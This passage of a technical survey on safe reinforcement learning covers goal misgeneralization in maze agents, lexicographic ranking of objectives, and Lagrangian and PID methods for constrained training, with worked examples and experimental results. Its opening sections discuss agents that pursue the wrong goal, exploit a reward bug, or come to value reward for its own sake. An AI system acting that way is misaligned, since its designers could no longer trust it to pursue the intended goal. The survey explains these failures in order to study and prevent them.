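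Learnability also seems a doubtful defence against goal misgeneralization, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested it for this purpose. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its success rate is 0 on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the learnability of those levels is also 0. Mead and colleagues' estimate has a similar risk, because it gives a score of 0 to any level the learner has never solved. They added this rule to exclude impossible levels, but a level can also go unsolved because the learner consistently pursues the wrong goal. To tell the two cases apart, the learner would need to solve some levels by chance, perhaps early in training when its behaviour is still random.

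### Limits on what levels can teach

Distinguishing levels help only if the reward is correct in them. A designer who has always seen the cheese in the corner might write the reward as "+1 for reaching the corner". That reward is correct in almost every training level, but in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere, it trains the mouse to ignore the cheese. A regret-maximising adversary could make a faulty reward more harmful. If a programming error lets the mouse earn a huge reward in one maze in a thousand, its regret there is large until it learns to exploit the error, so the adversary will keep choosing that maze.

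No choice of training levels can separate the intended goal from the goal of earning reward for its own sake, because both goals favor the same behavior wherever the reward is correct. Whether training instils the second goal is a separate question, discussed later.

Training must also include distinguishing levels or be able to generate them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. In the main maze experiments, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting position, but these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, and it failed when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels. When the researchers also let it move the cheese, it succeeded even with that mix.

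The designer did not need to know that the mouse might prefer corners, but the level generator had to be able to put the cheese somewhere else. Varying the training situations this way is much harder for a robot or a driverless car than in a grid, because the simulator may lack the feature that separates the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other methods for such cases, such as having the agent ask an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

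The timing of the distinguishing levels may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different object. Afterwards they let each agent choose between pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour.

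Their model of this process gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training raises the values of the current target's features only until the total is high enough for the agent to pursue it reliably. Suppose that total is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained on a red cross ends with a value of 1 for red and 1 for cross. If its next target is a black cross, the shape already contributes 1, so training adds only 0.5 to each of the target's features:

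| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross | If trained only on the black cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Offered a red ring and a black ring, the agent would prefer the red one, although its latest training rewarded black.

By analogy, a mouse that first learned to value the corner might keep some of that preference after training on a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Regret-based selection should counter this preference, but only while it lowers the mouse's reward in some available training level. Brown and Young did not test such methods, and they trained each agent only once, with a single algorithm and network design. Training order also explained a fairly small part of the differences between their agents, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

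## Ranking objectives so that the first always wins

A lexicographic order compares policies on the second objective only if they tie on the first, just as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if their first letters are the same. If safety ranks above usefulness, the designer wants the most useful policy among those that are as safe as possible, and no gain in usefulness can make up for a loss of safety. A single Markov reward cannot rank policies this way, so lexicographic methods give each objective its own reward and consider the objectives in order.

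Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári introduced ranked objectives to reinforcement learning in 1998. According to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023), the three wanted to resolve conflicts like the one in the paradox of Buridan's ass, where a donkey starves because it cannot choose between two piles of hay. An agent that adds a reward for moving left to an equal reward for moving right has the same problem. Ranking one reward above the other removes the conflict.

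Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the 1998 algorithm and proved when it works. Their motivating example is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in which protecting humans comes before obeying them, and obeying them comes before self-preservation. They define the best policies by elimination:

1. Start with all policies.
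2. Find the best expected return that any of them achieves on the top-ranked objective, and keep only the policies that achieve it.
3. Among those, keep the policies with the best return on the next objective, and continue down the ranking.

The policies that remain are lexicographically optimal. A looser version keeps, in each round, every policy whose return is within a set distance ε of the best.

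### Filtering actions

No algorithm can check every policy, so the value-based version of the method applies the ranking to the actions in each state. The learner keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective and chooses an action as follows:

1. With a small probability, which shrinks over time, pick any action at random.
2. Otherwise, find the highest Q-value on the top-ranked objective and discard every action that falls more than a tolerance τ below it.
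3. Do the same with the next objective, considering only the actions that are left.
4. After the last objective, pick at random from the remaining actions.

After each step, the learner makes the usual Q-learning update for every objective, but takes the maximum only over next actions that pass the filters of all higher-ranked objectives. Otherwise, the Q-values for usefulness, for example, could depend on actions that the safety objective rules out. The top-ranked objective has no filter above it, so its Q-values are the same as if it were the only objective.

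Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. Once the Q-values for safety are accurate enough, the set of actions that pass the safety filter stops changing. Learning about usefulness is then ordinary Q-learning with fewer actions, so the Q-values for usefulness converge too. The same argument applies to the next objective in the ranking.

The theorem requires the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, bounded rewards, and either a discount factor below 1 or episodes that end under every policy. The most demanding condition is that, for every objective, τ must be positive but smaller than the gap between the Q-values of any two actions in any state. Read literally, this rules out exact ties, and without ties the lower-ranked objectives would never matter. The condition makes sense if it covers only actions whose values differ. Even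 then, a designer generally cannot know the smallest gap in advance, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the tolerance does

Suppose action A scores 1.00 on safety and 0 on usefulness, while action B scores 0.98 on safety and 10 on usefulness. With a tolerance of 0.01, the filter discards B and the agent chooses A. With a tolerance of 0.05, both actions pass and the agent chooses B.

A small error in estimating the top-ranked objective can also flip this choice. If the learner overestimates B's safety by 0.02, the two actions appear equally safe, and the agent chooses B even with a tolerance of 0.01, getting a usefulness of 10 instead of 0.

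A tolerance of zero does not solve this. Suppose two routes are equally safe, but after some training the agent estimates their safety at 1.000 and 0.997. With zero tolerance, it takes the first route even if the second is far more useful. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as the special case of theirs with τ = 0. They suggest lowering the tolerance slowly during training, because if it shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the agent may discard actions that are in fact tied.

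For a tolerance that is too large for the convergence theorem, they prove a weaker guarantee. In the long run, the policy's return on the top-ranked objective falls short of the best possible by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as large as 1, even in a problem with a single state. Suppose one action gives a safety reward of 0.01 at every step and the other gives 0. An agent that always takes the safer action has a safety return of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. The other action has a Q-value of 0.99, which is within the tolerance, because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent will take the safer action at every later step. But the agent faces the same choice at the next step, and if the less safe action is more useful, it takes that action every time. Its safety return is then 0, although no single decision appeared to reduce the safety return by more than 0.01.

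To limit the total loss to 0.01 with this discount factor, the designer would need a tolerance of 0.0001. Neural network estimates are rarely that accurate, so a tolerance small enough to make the guarantee useful may cause the agent to miss real ties.

The same bound holds for the second-ranked objective, but not necessarily for the third or any below it. Suppose a car's objectives are safety, speed and comfort, in that order. The tolerance may allow an action that is faster but very slightly less safe than the safest one. This action could be far less comfortable than any that a strict ranking would choose. The policy is also not guaranteed to settle and may keep switching between actions, though Skalse and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely.

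### Learning each objective on a slower timescale

The filter has to compare every action, which is impractical for actions such as setting the forces on a robot's joints. Skalse and colleagues developed a policy gradient version for such problems. In principle, it could first train the policy on safety, record the level k it reaches, and then maximise usefulness while keeping safety at or above k − τ. A multiplier λ sets the penalty for falling below that level.

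Training in separate stages can be slow, so the algorithm trains on all objectives at once but with different learning rates. Let β₁ be the rate for safety and β₂ the rate for usefulness. The ratio β₂/β₁ shrinks towards zero during training, so that safety has in effect already converged whenever usefulness changes the policy noticeably. With K₁ and K₂ as the two training objectives, each update moves the policy's parameters by

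(β₁ + λβ₂) ∇K₁ + β₂ ∇K₂

At any moment, this is an ordinary weighted sum, but safety's weight relative to usefulness, β₁/β₂ + λ, grows without limit. The algorithm can therefore approach a strict ranking that no fixed weight can express in every environment. A real training run stops while this relative weight is still finite.

The method has the same convergence guarantee as the single-objective algorithm it is built on. With A2C, a simple policy gradient method, the guarantee covers only a local optimum, so the agent may settle on a mediocre level of safety and then become as useful as possible at that level. With PPO, the guarantee covers the global optimum, but only for a particular type of two-layer network, and the remaining error disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide.

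### Ranking compared with a limit

A designer needs to know less about the environment to rank objectives than to set a constraint. Suppose the safest possible policy for a delivery robot still causes 0.2 collisions a day. If the designer sets a limit of 0.1, no policy can meet it. If the limit is 1, the robot may collide five times as often as necessary. If the designer instead ranks safety first, training pushes the robot toward 0.2 without the designer having to know that number.

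The drawback is that the robot will also give up any amount of useful work to reduce collisions from 0.201 to 0.2. A designer who would accept one collision a day in return for much faster deliveries wants a limit on collisions rather than a ranking of objectives.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer could also put hints about how to solve a task into a lower-ranked reward, which would guide learning without changing what counts as the best result on the main objective. They note that their algorithms are meant to produce a safe final policy, but do not keep the agent safe during training.

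### Three test environments

Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic agents with three constrained methods in simulated environments, running each algorithm ten times. The lexicographic agents ranked low cost first and high reward second. The constrained methods had preset limits on expected cost, such as 10 in the first environment, 5 in the second and 1 in the third. These methods gave agents no incentive to reduce cost below the limits, so the comparison slightly favours the lexicographic agents on safety.

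| Environment | Reward | Cost | Lexicographic Q-learning | Lexicographic policy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Keeping a pole high | Leaving a safe zone | Safe, with the most reward of the safer agents | Safe, with less reward |
| GridNav | Reaching a goal quickly | Entering unsafe squares | Safest, but no reward | Less safe, with the most reward |
| Intersection | Reaching the other side | Collisions | As costly as acting at random | As costly as acting at random |

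In CartSafe, the Q-learning agent earned about as much reward as agents trained without regard for cost. Varying its tolerance from 0 to 1 changed its performance only gradually.

In GridNav, the same kind of agent was the safest but never earned any reward. Skalse and colleagues do not explain why, but the strict ranking may be the cause. The environment moves the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, so any route near an unsafe square carries some risk. If staying away from the goal lowers the expected cost even slightly, a strict ranking favors staying away, however large the reward for reaching the goal. The policy gradient agents incurred a somewhat higher cost and earned the most reward of any constrained or lexicographic method.

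The tolerance in GridNav and Intersection was 5% of the best Q-value. When the Q-value measures expected harm, this tolerance allows more additional harm in more dangerous states. If the best action has an expected harm of 10, the agent may accept an extra 0.5, but if the best action has an expected harm of 0.1, it may accept only an extra 0.005.

Intersection was too hard for every algorithm. All of them caused about as many collisions as a car driven at random, but they learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their agents "fail gracefully" by improving the lower-ranked objective when the top-ranked one is too difficult.

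Whether this is graceful depends on why safety did not improve. If no policy could have reduced collisions, then all policies tie on safety, and the agent was right to optimise for arrival. If safer driving was possible but the agents failed to learn it, the filter let actions through only because their safety estimates were too similar. A designer who ranked safety first would probably prefer that car to stay parked. But a ranking does not set a level of safety below which the agent should stop pursuing the other objectives, so the designer would have to add one, for example by giving the lower-ranked reward only once safety reaches a set level.

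### Thresholds that make an agent miss its goal

Designers often want a less strict ranking. A traveller might care about cost only if the trip takes no more than 30 minutes (an absolute threshold), or no more than 20% longer than the fastest route (a relative tolerance). Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show that such rules can cause Q-learning to fail.

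Q-learning takes its targets from the Bellman equation, which assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state. With thresholds, the agent may instead choose an action that is only good enough on the top-ranked objective because it is better on a lower-ranked one. The Q-values then describe a policy that the agent does not follow.

In their example, an agent in a small maze should above all reach a goal, which earns a reward of 1, and should also avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps but crosses a bad tile. A detour around it takes four steps. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values for reaching the goal are:

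| Position | Best action | Value | Alternative | Value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cross the bad tile | 0.9 | Take the detour | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| Beside the goal | Enter the goal | 1 | Bump into the wall | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent should take the detour and then enter the goal. It can take the detour only if the tolerance is at least 0.171, but that tolerance also lets it bump into the wall, which reduces the return by only 0.1. The lower-ranked objective does not penalise bumping into the wall, because no bad tile is involved, so the agent may do it forever. A fixed tolerance can produce the desired behaviour only if γ is below about 0.62, and designers usually set γ close to 1.

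An absolute threshold has the same problem. Any threshold low enough to permit the detour, which has a value of 0.729, also permits bumping into the wall, which has a value of 0.9. A strict ranking avoids the endless delay but sends the agent across the bad tile, because discounting turns the objective of reaching the goal into reaching it as fast as possible. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable has the same value, so the agent again has no reason to enter the goal.

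Tercan and Prabhu found a related problem in a longer maze with several rows of bad tiles, some worse than others. Each detour adds two steps, so a sensible agent would detour around only the worst tiles. No single threshold or tolerance for the whole maze produces this behaviour. Discounting shrinks the values far from the goal, so a fixed tolerance that permits a detour near the goal also permits every earlier one.

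One attempted repair of the method based the Q-values on the actions the agent would really take, but this caused the policy to oscillate. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the agent is beside the goal and plans to enter it. Bumping into the wall first is then worth 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the agent may start doing that instead. If it keeps bumping into the wall, it never reaches the goal, and the estimated value of bumping falls. Once the estimate drops below 0.8, the agent goes back to entering the goal, the estimate rises to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. A buffer around the threshold can steady the policy, but the result then depends on the initial Q-values.

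Some thresholds depend on what happened earlier in the episode, and adding memory to the state can again help. For a driver with a fixed toll budget, Tercan and Prabhu add the remaining budget to the state. The driver receives a reward for the destination if the trip stays within budget and a penalty proportional to the overspend otherwise. With several ranked thresholds, however, the designer must find out how many can be met together. Testing them one at a time takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to tell whether a set of thresholds is impossible to meet or the agent just needs more training.

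### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Policy gradient methods avoid some of these problems because they do not need to learn the values of an optimal policy. They can enforce a ranking by changing the direction of each update. Let g₁ be the gradient for safety and g₂ the gradient for usefulness. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, a small step along g₂ reduces safety. The remedy is to remove the conflicting part:

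d = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁

For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), then the projection is d = (0, 1). This update still improves usefulness but no longer moves against safety.

The projection protects higher-ranked objectives only when steps are infinitely small. On a round hill, a straight step sideways ends slightly lower, even though the slope in that direction is zero at the starting point. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the update to point somewhat uphill on every higher-ranked objective, by keeping it at a set angle inside the permitted region. They prove that sufficiently small steps of this kind never reduce the higher-ranked objectives if those objectives are smooth and concave, which is rarely true with neural networks.

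Their algorithm often failed in practice. In a maze where the main objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy with a 90% success rate. In a maze where the main objective was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did. In a third test, with six objectives, the algorithm succeeded where thresholded Q-learning and the plain projection failed, but only with a suitable angle.

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) return to the plain projection and add two improvements. The first is a faster way to find the permitted direction closest to the lowest-ranked objective's gradient. With three objectives, it took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the fastest general-purpose solver they tested, though the advantage disappeared at around 100 objectives. The second addresses objectives that stop progressing because the projected update no longer helps them. Before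 each update, the algorithm picks a random number N and considers only the top N objectives, so some updates consider only the top-ranked one.

They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. The average returns over ten runs were:

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
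| Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic PPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without the random choice of N | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, but it earned much less for reaching the goal. When the researchers added a second goal, only the full method completed every task, whichever goal ranked higher. Without the random choice of N, the agent got the order of the two goals wrong, earning 199 on the higher-ranked goal and 604 on the lower-ranked one. Qiu and colleagues explain that the agent gathered most of its early experience near the lower-ranked goal, which made its gradients for the other objectives unreliable. A projection can protect an objective only if the estimate of its gradient is accurate.

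Judged strictly by priority, LPPG-RL would still rank last in the table, because it scored 98 instead of 100 on the most important objective. Qiu and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to random exploration during training. They got a similar result when they trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. Compared with PPO trained on a weighted sum, LPPG-RL raised the forward reward from 62 to 108 and cut the energy cost from 27 to 16, but the top-ranked reward for staying upright fell from 571 to 543. That drop is within the spread between runs, and they attribute it to their random choice of N, which leaves only part of the training for staying upright.

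Their guarantee is also weakest when objectives conflict. It requires each step to be no larger than

2 (gᵢ · d) / (Lᵢ |d|²)

for every objective i, where Lᵢ measures how quickly that objective's slope can change. After a plain projection, however, gᵢ · d is exactly zero for at least one conflicting objective, as in the example with d = (0, 1). The largest step covered by the guarantee is then zero.

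### Learning lower-ranked tasks within the limits of higher-ranked ones

Rietz and colleagues apply the action filter to problems with continuous actions. Their method, PSQD, first learns each task separately. It then works down the ranking and retrains each lower-ranked task using only the actions that all higher-ranked tasks permit. With two tasks, the combined Q-value of an action is

Q₂(s, a) if Q₁(s, a) is within ε of the best, and −∞ otherwise

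The agent never chooses an action with a value of −∞. Since there are infinitely many actions, PSQD draws candidates from the policies it has already learned and rejects the actions that a higher-ranked task forbids.

Rietz and colleagues point out that this turns the ranking into a single reward. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because those concern finite rewards that a designer can write down in advance. Here the reward can be −∞, and it depends on Q-values that the agent has to learn in each environment.

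The researchers tested PSQD on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. When they combined the two separately learned tasks without retraining, the agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U, because it had learned to head straight for the goal without the obstacle filter blocking its way. After retraining, it learned to leave the U and go around, and performed about as well as a standard path-planning algorithm. The retraining needed only data that had already been collected.

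PSQD was the only one of six methods that had no collisions while learning to reach the goal. It earned less reward for the journey than some of the others, which took short cuts through the obstacle. To be this safe during training, the agent must already have learned to avoid the obstacle from experience gained elsewhere, for instance in a simulator. PSQD also worked on a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions. The arm moved around a forbidden area, while an agent that added the two tasks' Q-values went through it.

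The designer still has to choose each ε by hand, on a Q-value scale that may be hard to interpret. As in the single-state example, small permitted losses can also add up over many steps. Rietz and colleagues suggest examining the Q-values in important states and setting ε to exclude unwanted actions there. The same ε may still be too loose in other states, or so strict that it leaves almost no actions for the lower-ranked tasks.

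## Constraints with an adjustable price, and why training oscillates

A designer who would accept one collision a day from the delivery robot can set that as a limit and let the robot maximise its reward within it. The standard method penalises the robot for each collision, raising the penalty while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it when the robot is below the limit. The designer therefore does not need to know the right penalty in advance. But the method adjusts the penalty in response to violations that have already happened, so the collision rate can swing above and below the limit during training.

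### A limit and its price

In a constrained decision problem, usually called a constrained Markov decision process, the learner receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The Lagrangian combines the two quantities, using a multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the price:

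L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ]

This formula can be read as a game in which one player chooses π to make L large and the other chooses λ to make it small. If the policy exceeds the limit, the second player can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the second player's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to J(π). The first player therefore does best with the permitted policy with the highest return.

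Training alternates between the two players:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost.
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + K_I [ J_C(π) − d ]), where K_I is the price's learning rate.
3. Update the policy to increase J(π) − λJ_C(π).

The theory normally assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the price rises indefinitely.

Two methods brought such constraints to neural networks. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it. It relies on a bound on how much the returns of two similar policies can differ, and projects each update back towards the permitted region, which requires a slow search. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), from 2018, subtracts the cost multiplied by its price from the reward and trains on the result. Its convergence proof requires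 the price to change more slowly than the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. It also notes that simple Lagrangian methods had matched or beaten CPO in an earlier comparison.

### Why the price overshoots

The two-action example shows the problem in its purest form. Action A has a reward and a cost of 1, action B has neither, and the limit is 0.3. If x is the probability of A, the Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 0.3), and its slope in x is 1 − λ. Suppose x changes at that rate and the price changes at 25 times the violation:

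x′ = 1 − λ

λ′ = 25(x − 0.3)

If training starts at x = 0.3 and λ = 0, the solution is x = 0.3 + 0.2 sin 5t and λ = 1 − cos 5t. One cycle looks like this:

| Time | Probability of A | Price | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | A is free, so its probability rises |
| 0.31 | 0.5 | 1 | The price is right, but the violation pushes it higher |
| 0.63 | 0.3 | 2 | The probability is right, but the high price pushes it lower |
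| 0.94 | 0.1 | 1 | The price is right, but the unused room pushes it lower |
| 1.26 | 0.3 | 0 | The cycle starts again |

The policy swings between 0.1 and 0.5 forever, so it breaks the limit half the time and is correct only on average. The price peaks a quarter of a cycle after the violation does. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in a simulated four-legged robot.

They build on John Platt and Alan Barr's 1980s analysis of when such a swing dies out. Let x now stand for all the policy's parameters, f for the quantity to minimise (here, minus the return), and g for the violation J_C − d. To keep the derivation simple, we treat the limit as an exact target, so g should be 0.

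1. The parameters follow x′ = −∇f − λ∇g, and the price follows λ′ = αg, where α is its learning rate.
2. Differentiating the first equation gives x″ = −Ax′ − λ′∇g. The matrix A = ∇²f + λ∇²g measures the curvature of the return and the cost.
3. Substituting for λ′ gives x″ + Ax′ + αg∇g = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and Ax′ acts as friction. If A is positive definite, meaning it slows movement in every direction, the policy settles at a solution that meets the limit, perhaps after oscillating. In the two-action example, reward and cost are linear in x, so A is 0 and there is no friction.

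Adjusting the price faster makes the swings in x smaller but does not stop them. Raising the adjustment rate from 25 to 100 halves the swings, so x moves between 0.2 and 0.4. The price still swings between 0 and 2, but twice as often.

### What the proportional and derivative terms add

Engineers have long dealt with this kind of overshoot in machines, for example when a heater responds too late to the temperature. The ordinary price update corresponds to what they call integral control, because the price is a running sum of past violations. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

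λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Here Δ is the current violation, I is the running sum of violations (with a floor of 0), and D is the latest increase in cost, or 0 if the cost fell.

The proportional term makes the price respond at once. In the two-action example, a term of strength 10 changes the equation of motion to

x″ + 10x′ + 25(x − 0.3) = 0

and the solution becomes x = 0.3 + te^(−5t). The probability of A rises to 0.374, then returns to 0.3 without swinging below it. Other strengths give different results:

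| Proportional strength | Highest probability of A | Probability at t = 2 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.191 | Swings for ever |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.290 | Swings that shrink |
| 10 | 0.374 | 0.300 | One rise, quick return |
| 26 | 0.335 | 0.306 | One smaller rise, slow return |

In the general equation, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A. This addition is never negative, so it can only increase the friction.

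The proportional term cannot replace the running sum. Without the sum, the price in the example would be 10(x − 0.3), which reaches the necessary value of 1 only at x = 0.4, so the policy would permanently exceed the limit of 0.3.

The derivative term raises the price as soon as cost starts to climb, even if the policy is still within the limit, so it can prevent an overshoot instead of correcting it afterwards. In the example, a derivative term of strength 3 halves the swing but does not end it, because it adds no damping. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

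If the price starts at 0, even a well-tuned controller can raise it only in response to violations. In the example, the running sum must bring the price to 1, so with a rate of 25 the excess cost must add up to at least 1/25 = 0.04. Without a proportional term, every cycle adds another 0.08. Starting at the right price would avoid the excess, but the designer rarely knows that price.

### Results in Safety Gym

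Stooke and colleagues tested their method with PPO in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks. A robot has to reach goals or press buttons in an arena with randomly placed hazards, and it adds to its cost when it touches one. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The robots range from a simple point robot to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints.

With the ordinary price update, cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. In one of the harder tasks, where the Doggo robot had to press buttons, a proportional term of strength 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200 per episode. It also kept the reward high.

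The proportional term made the price's learning rate much easier to choose. In a task where Doggo had to reach goals with a cost limit of 50, the term reduced most oscillations to the level of noise at rates above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high at rates below 0.1, which left a thousandfold range of usable rates. Across four tasks, with four runs per setting, the term lowered total constraint violation during training at rates below 0.1.

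Without the proportional term, a rate of 0.1 also stopped the cost from oscillating in the button task, but the robot got less reward. The price jumped between extremes, as it does in the two-action example when it adjusts faster, and this interfered with learning the task. With a proportional term and a moderate rate, the price stayed steady enough for the robot to keep improving.

Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the same task. In another experiment, the cost limit increased from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. With derivative control, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to react.

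Two rescalings helped keep training stable. The first divides the policy update by 1 + λ, so that a high price does not cause huge steps. The second balances the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. Normally, if all rewards are multiplied by 10, the price must also be ten times as high, and the controller's settings no longer suit it. With the second rescaling, training looked nearly the same when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

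The paper reports most of these results as learning curves, which show a clear benefit in these tasks but are hard to summarize as a single percentage.

### Momentum, noise and an older method in disguise

Momentum, which carries part of each previous update into the next, is a standard way to speed up neural network training, but it can make the oscillations worse. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, prove that ordinary positive momentum on the price amounts to a negative proportional term. This term raises the price more strongly when violations are shrinking and less strongly when they are growing. In the two-action example, it makes each swing larger than the last.

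Their controller, νPI, has no derivative term but smooths the violation before applying the proportional one. With no smoothing, each update changes the price by

κ_i eₜ + κ_p (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

where eₜ is the current violation and κ_i and κ_p are the strengths of the two terms. Suppose κ_i = 1 and κ_p = 2. If the violation grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the price rises by 0.4 instead of the usual 0.2. If the violation shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the price falls by 0.1, although the policy still exceeds the limit. The ordinary update would raise it by another 0.1 and risk an overshoot.

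Sohrabi and colleagues tested νPI on constraints outside reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an image classifier could use at most 30% of the connections in each of several layers. The violation below is in percentage points, and a negative number means that the layer removed more connections than necessary:

| Price update | Violation across layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −27.8 to −5.2 | 84.1% |
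| Reset to 0 once the limit is met | 0.0 to 1.2 | 85.3% |
| νPI | −1.7 to 0.1 | 86.2% |

Proportional control also amplifies noise in the measured violation. In a test with ten fairness constraints, νPI without smoothing made the prices unstable. With heavy smoothing, it reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for the ordinary update, and the largest violation was about 1.7% for both. Noise is a serious concern in reinforcement learning because costs are estimated from a limited number of episodes, so Stooke and colleagues also smoothed their proportional and derivative terms.

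Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, connected these controllers to a method from 1969. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In the two-action example, a penalty of 5(x − 0.3)² changes the slope for the policy to

1 − λ − 10(x − 0.3)

A proportional term of strength 10 has exactly the same effect. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods produce the same sequence of parameters for constraints that require an exact value, if they start from matching values. For upper limits, the sequences can differ, but under standard conditions both methods converge to the same solutions from nearby starting points.

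The result also helps explain how strong the term should be. Near each solution, the oscillation disappears above some finite strength, which is 10 in the example. Making the term much stronger can slow convergence, as the row for 26 in the earlier table shows. The right strength depends on the solution, which the designer does not know before training.

The equivalence holds only if the policy takes a single gradient step between price updates. Stooke and colleagues took eight PPO steps for each price update, so the theorem does not cover their experiments.

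### How well damping holds up

Later comparisons have been less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID-controlled price and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reported a test in which PID control removed the oscillation but settled on a policy far from the best permitted one.

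*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a newer set of benchmark tasks, warns that in PID control, too strong a proportional term makes the price oscillate and too strong a derivative term makes it overreact to noise. Tuning is harder with several constraints, because a policy update that helps with one can affect the others. In a multi-constraint task in *LOCU* (2026), PID control kept costs fairly steady near their limits only in a narrow range of settings, compared with the thousandfold range that Stooke and colleagues found with one constraint.

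The evidence supports damping as a way to reduce oscillation, but not as a reliable way to improve the final policy. A heavily damped price can be stable and still make the policy too cautious.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes an update that uses a controller to estimate the total disturbance to the cost and compensate for it. The ordinary and PID updates have the same form as special cases of this one. The new update reduced oscillation in simulations but has not yet been tested on real robots.

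For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier λ, so the exact best response is to set λ to its maximum if the policy exceeds the cost limit and to 0 if it is below. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this "bang-bang" response by changing the objective for λ so that the best response can lie in between. The method met the average cost limit in all six settings tested.

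### An average policy and the final policy

Ordinary price updates do have a mathematical guarantee, but it typically applies to a mixture of all the policies from training. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that using this mixture means storing every intermediate policy and picking one at random. The limit holds on average over that random choice.

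In the two-action example, the mixture plays A 30% of the time on average, but half of the stored policies exceed the limit, and a third play A more than 40% of the time. A company that installs one network in all its cars picks only one policy from the mixture, so every car could receive a policy that plays A half the time. Averaging the networks' parameters does not fix this, because the resulting network does not generally behave like the average of the originals.

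Developers normally deploy the final policy, which this guarantee does not cover. Whether that policy is safe depends on when training stops. In the example, the policy plays A 10% of the time if training stops at t = 0.94 and 50% of the time if it stops at t = 1.57.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) defines last-iterate convergence to mean that the current policy's shortfall in return and its constraint violation both shrink to zero as training continues. Reaching the right price is not enough to achieve this, because all policies in the example score equally at a price of 1, so nothing keeps the learner at 30%.

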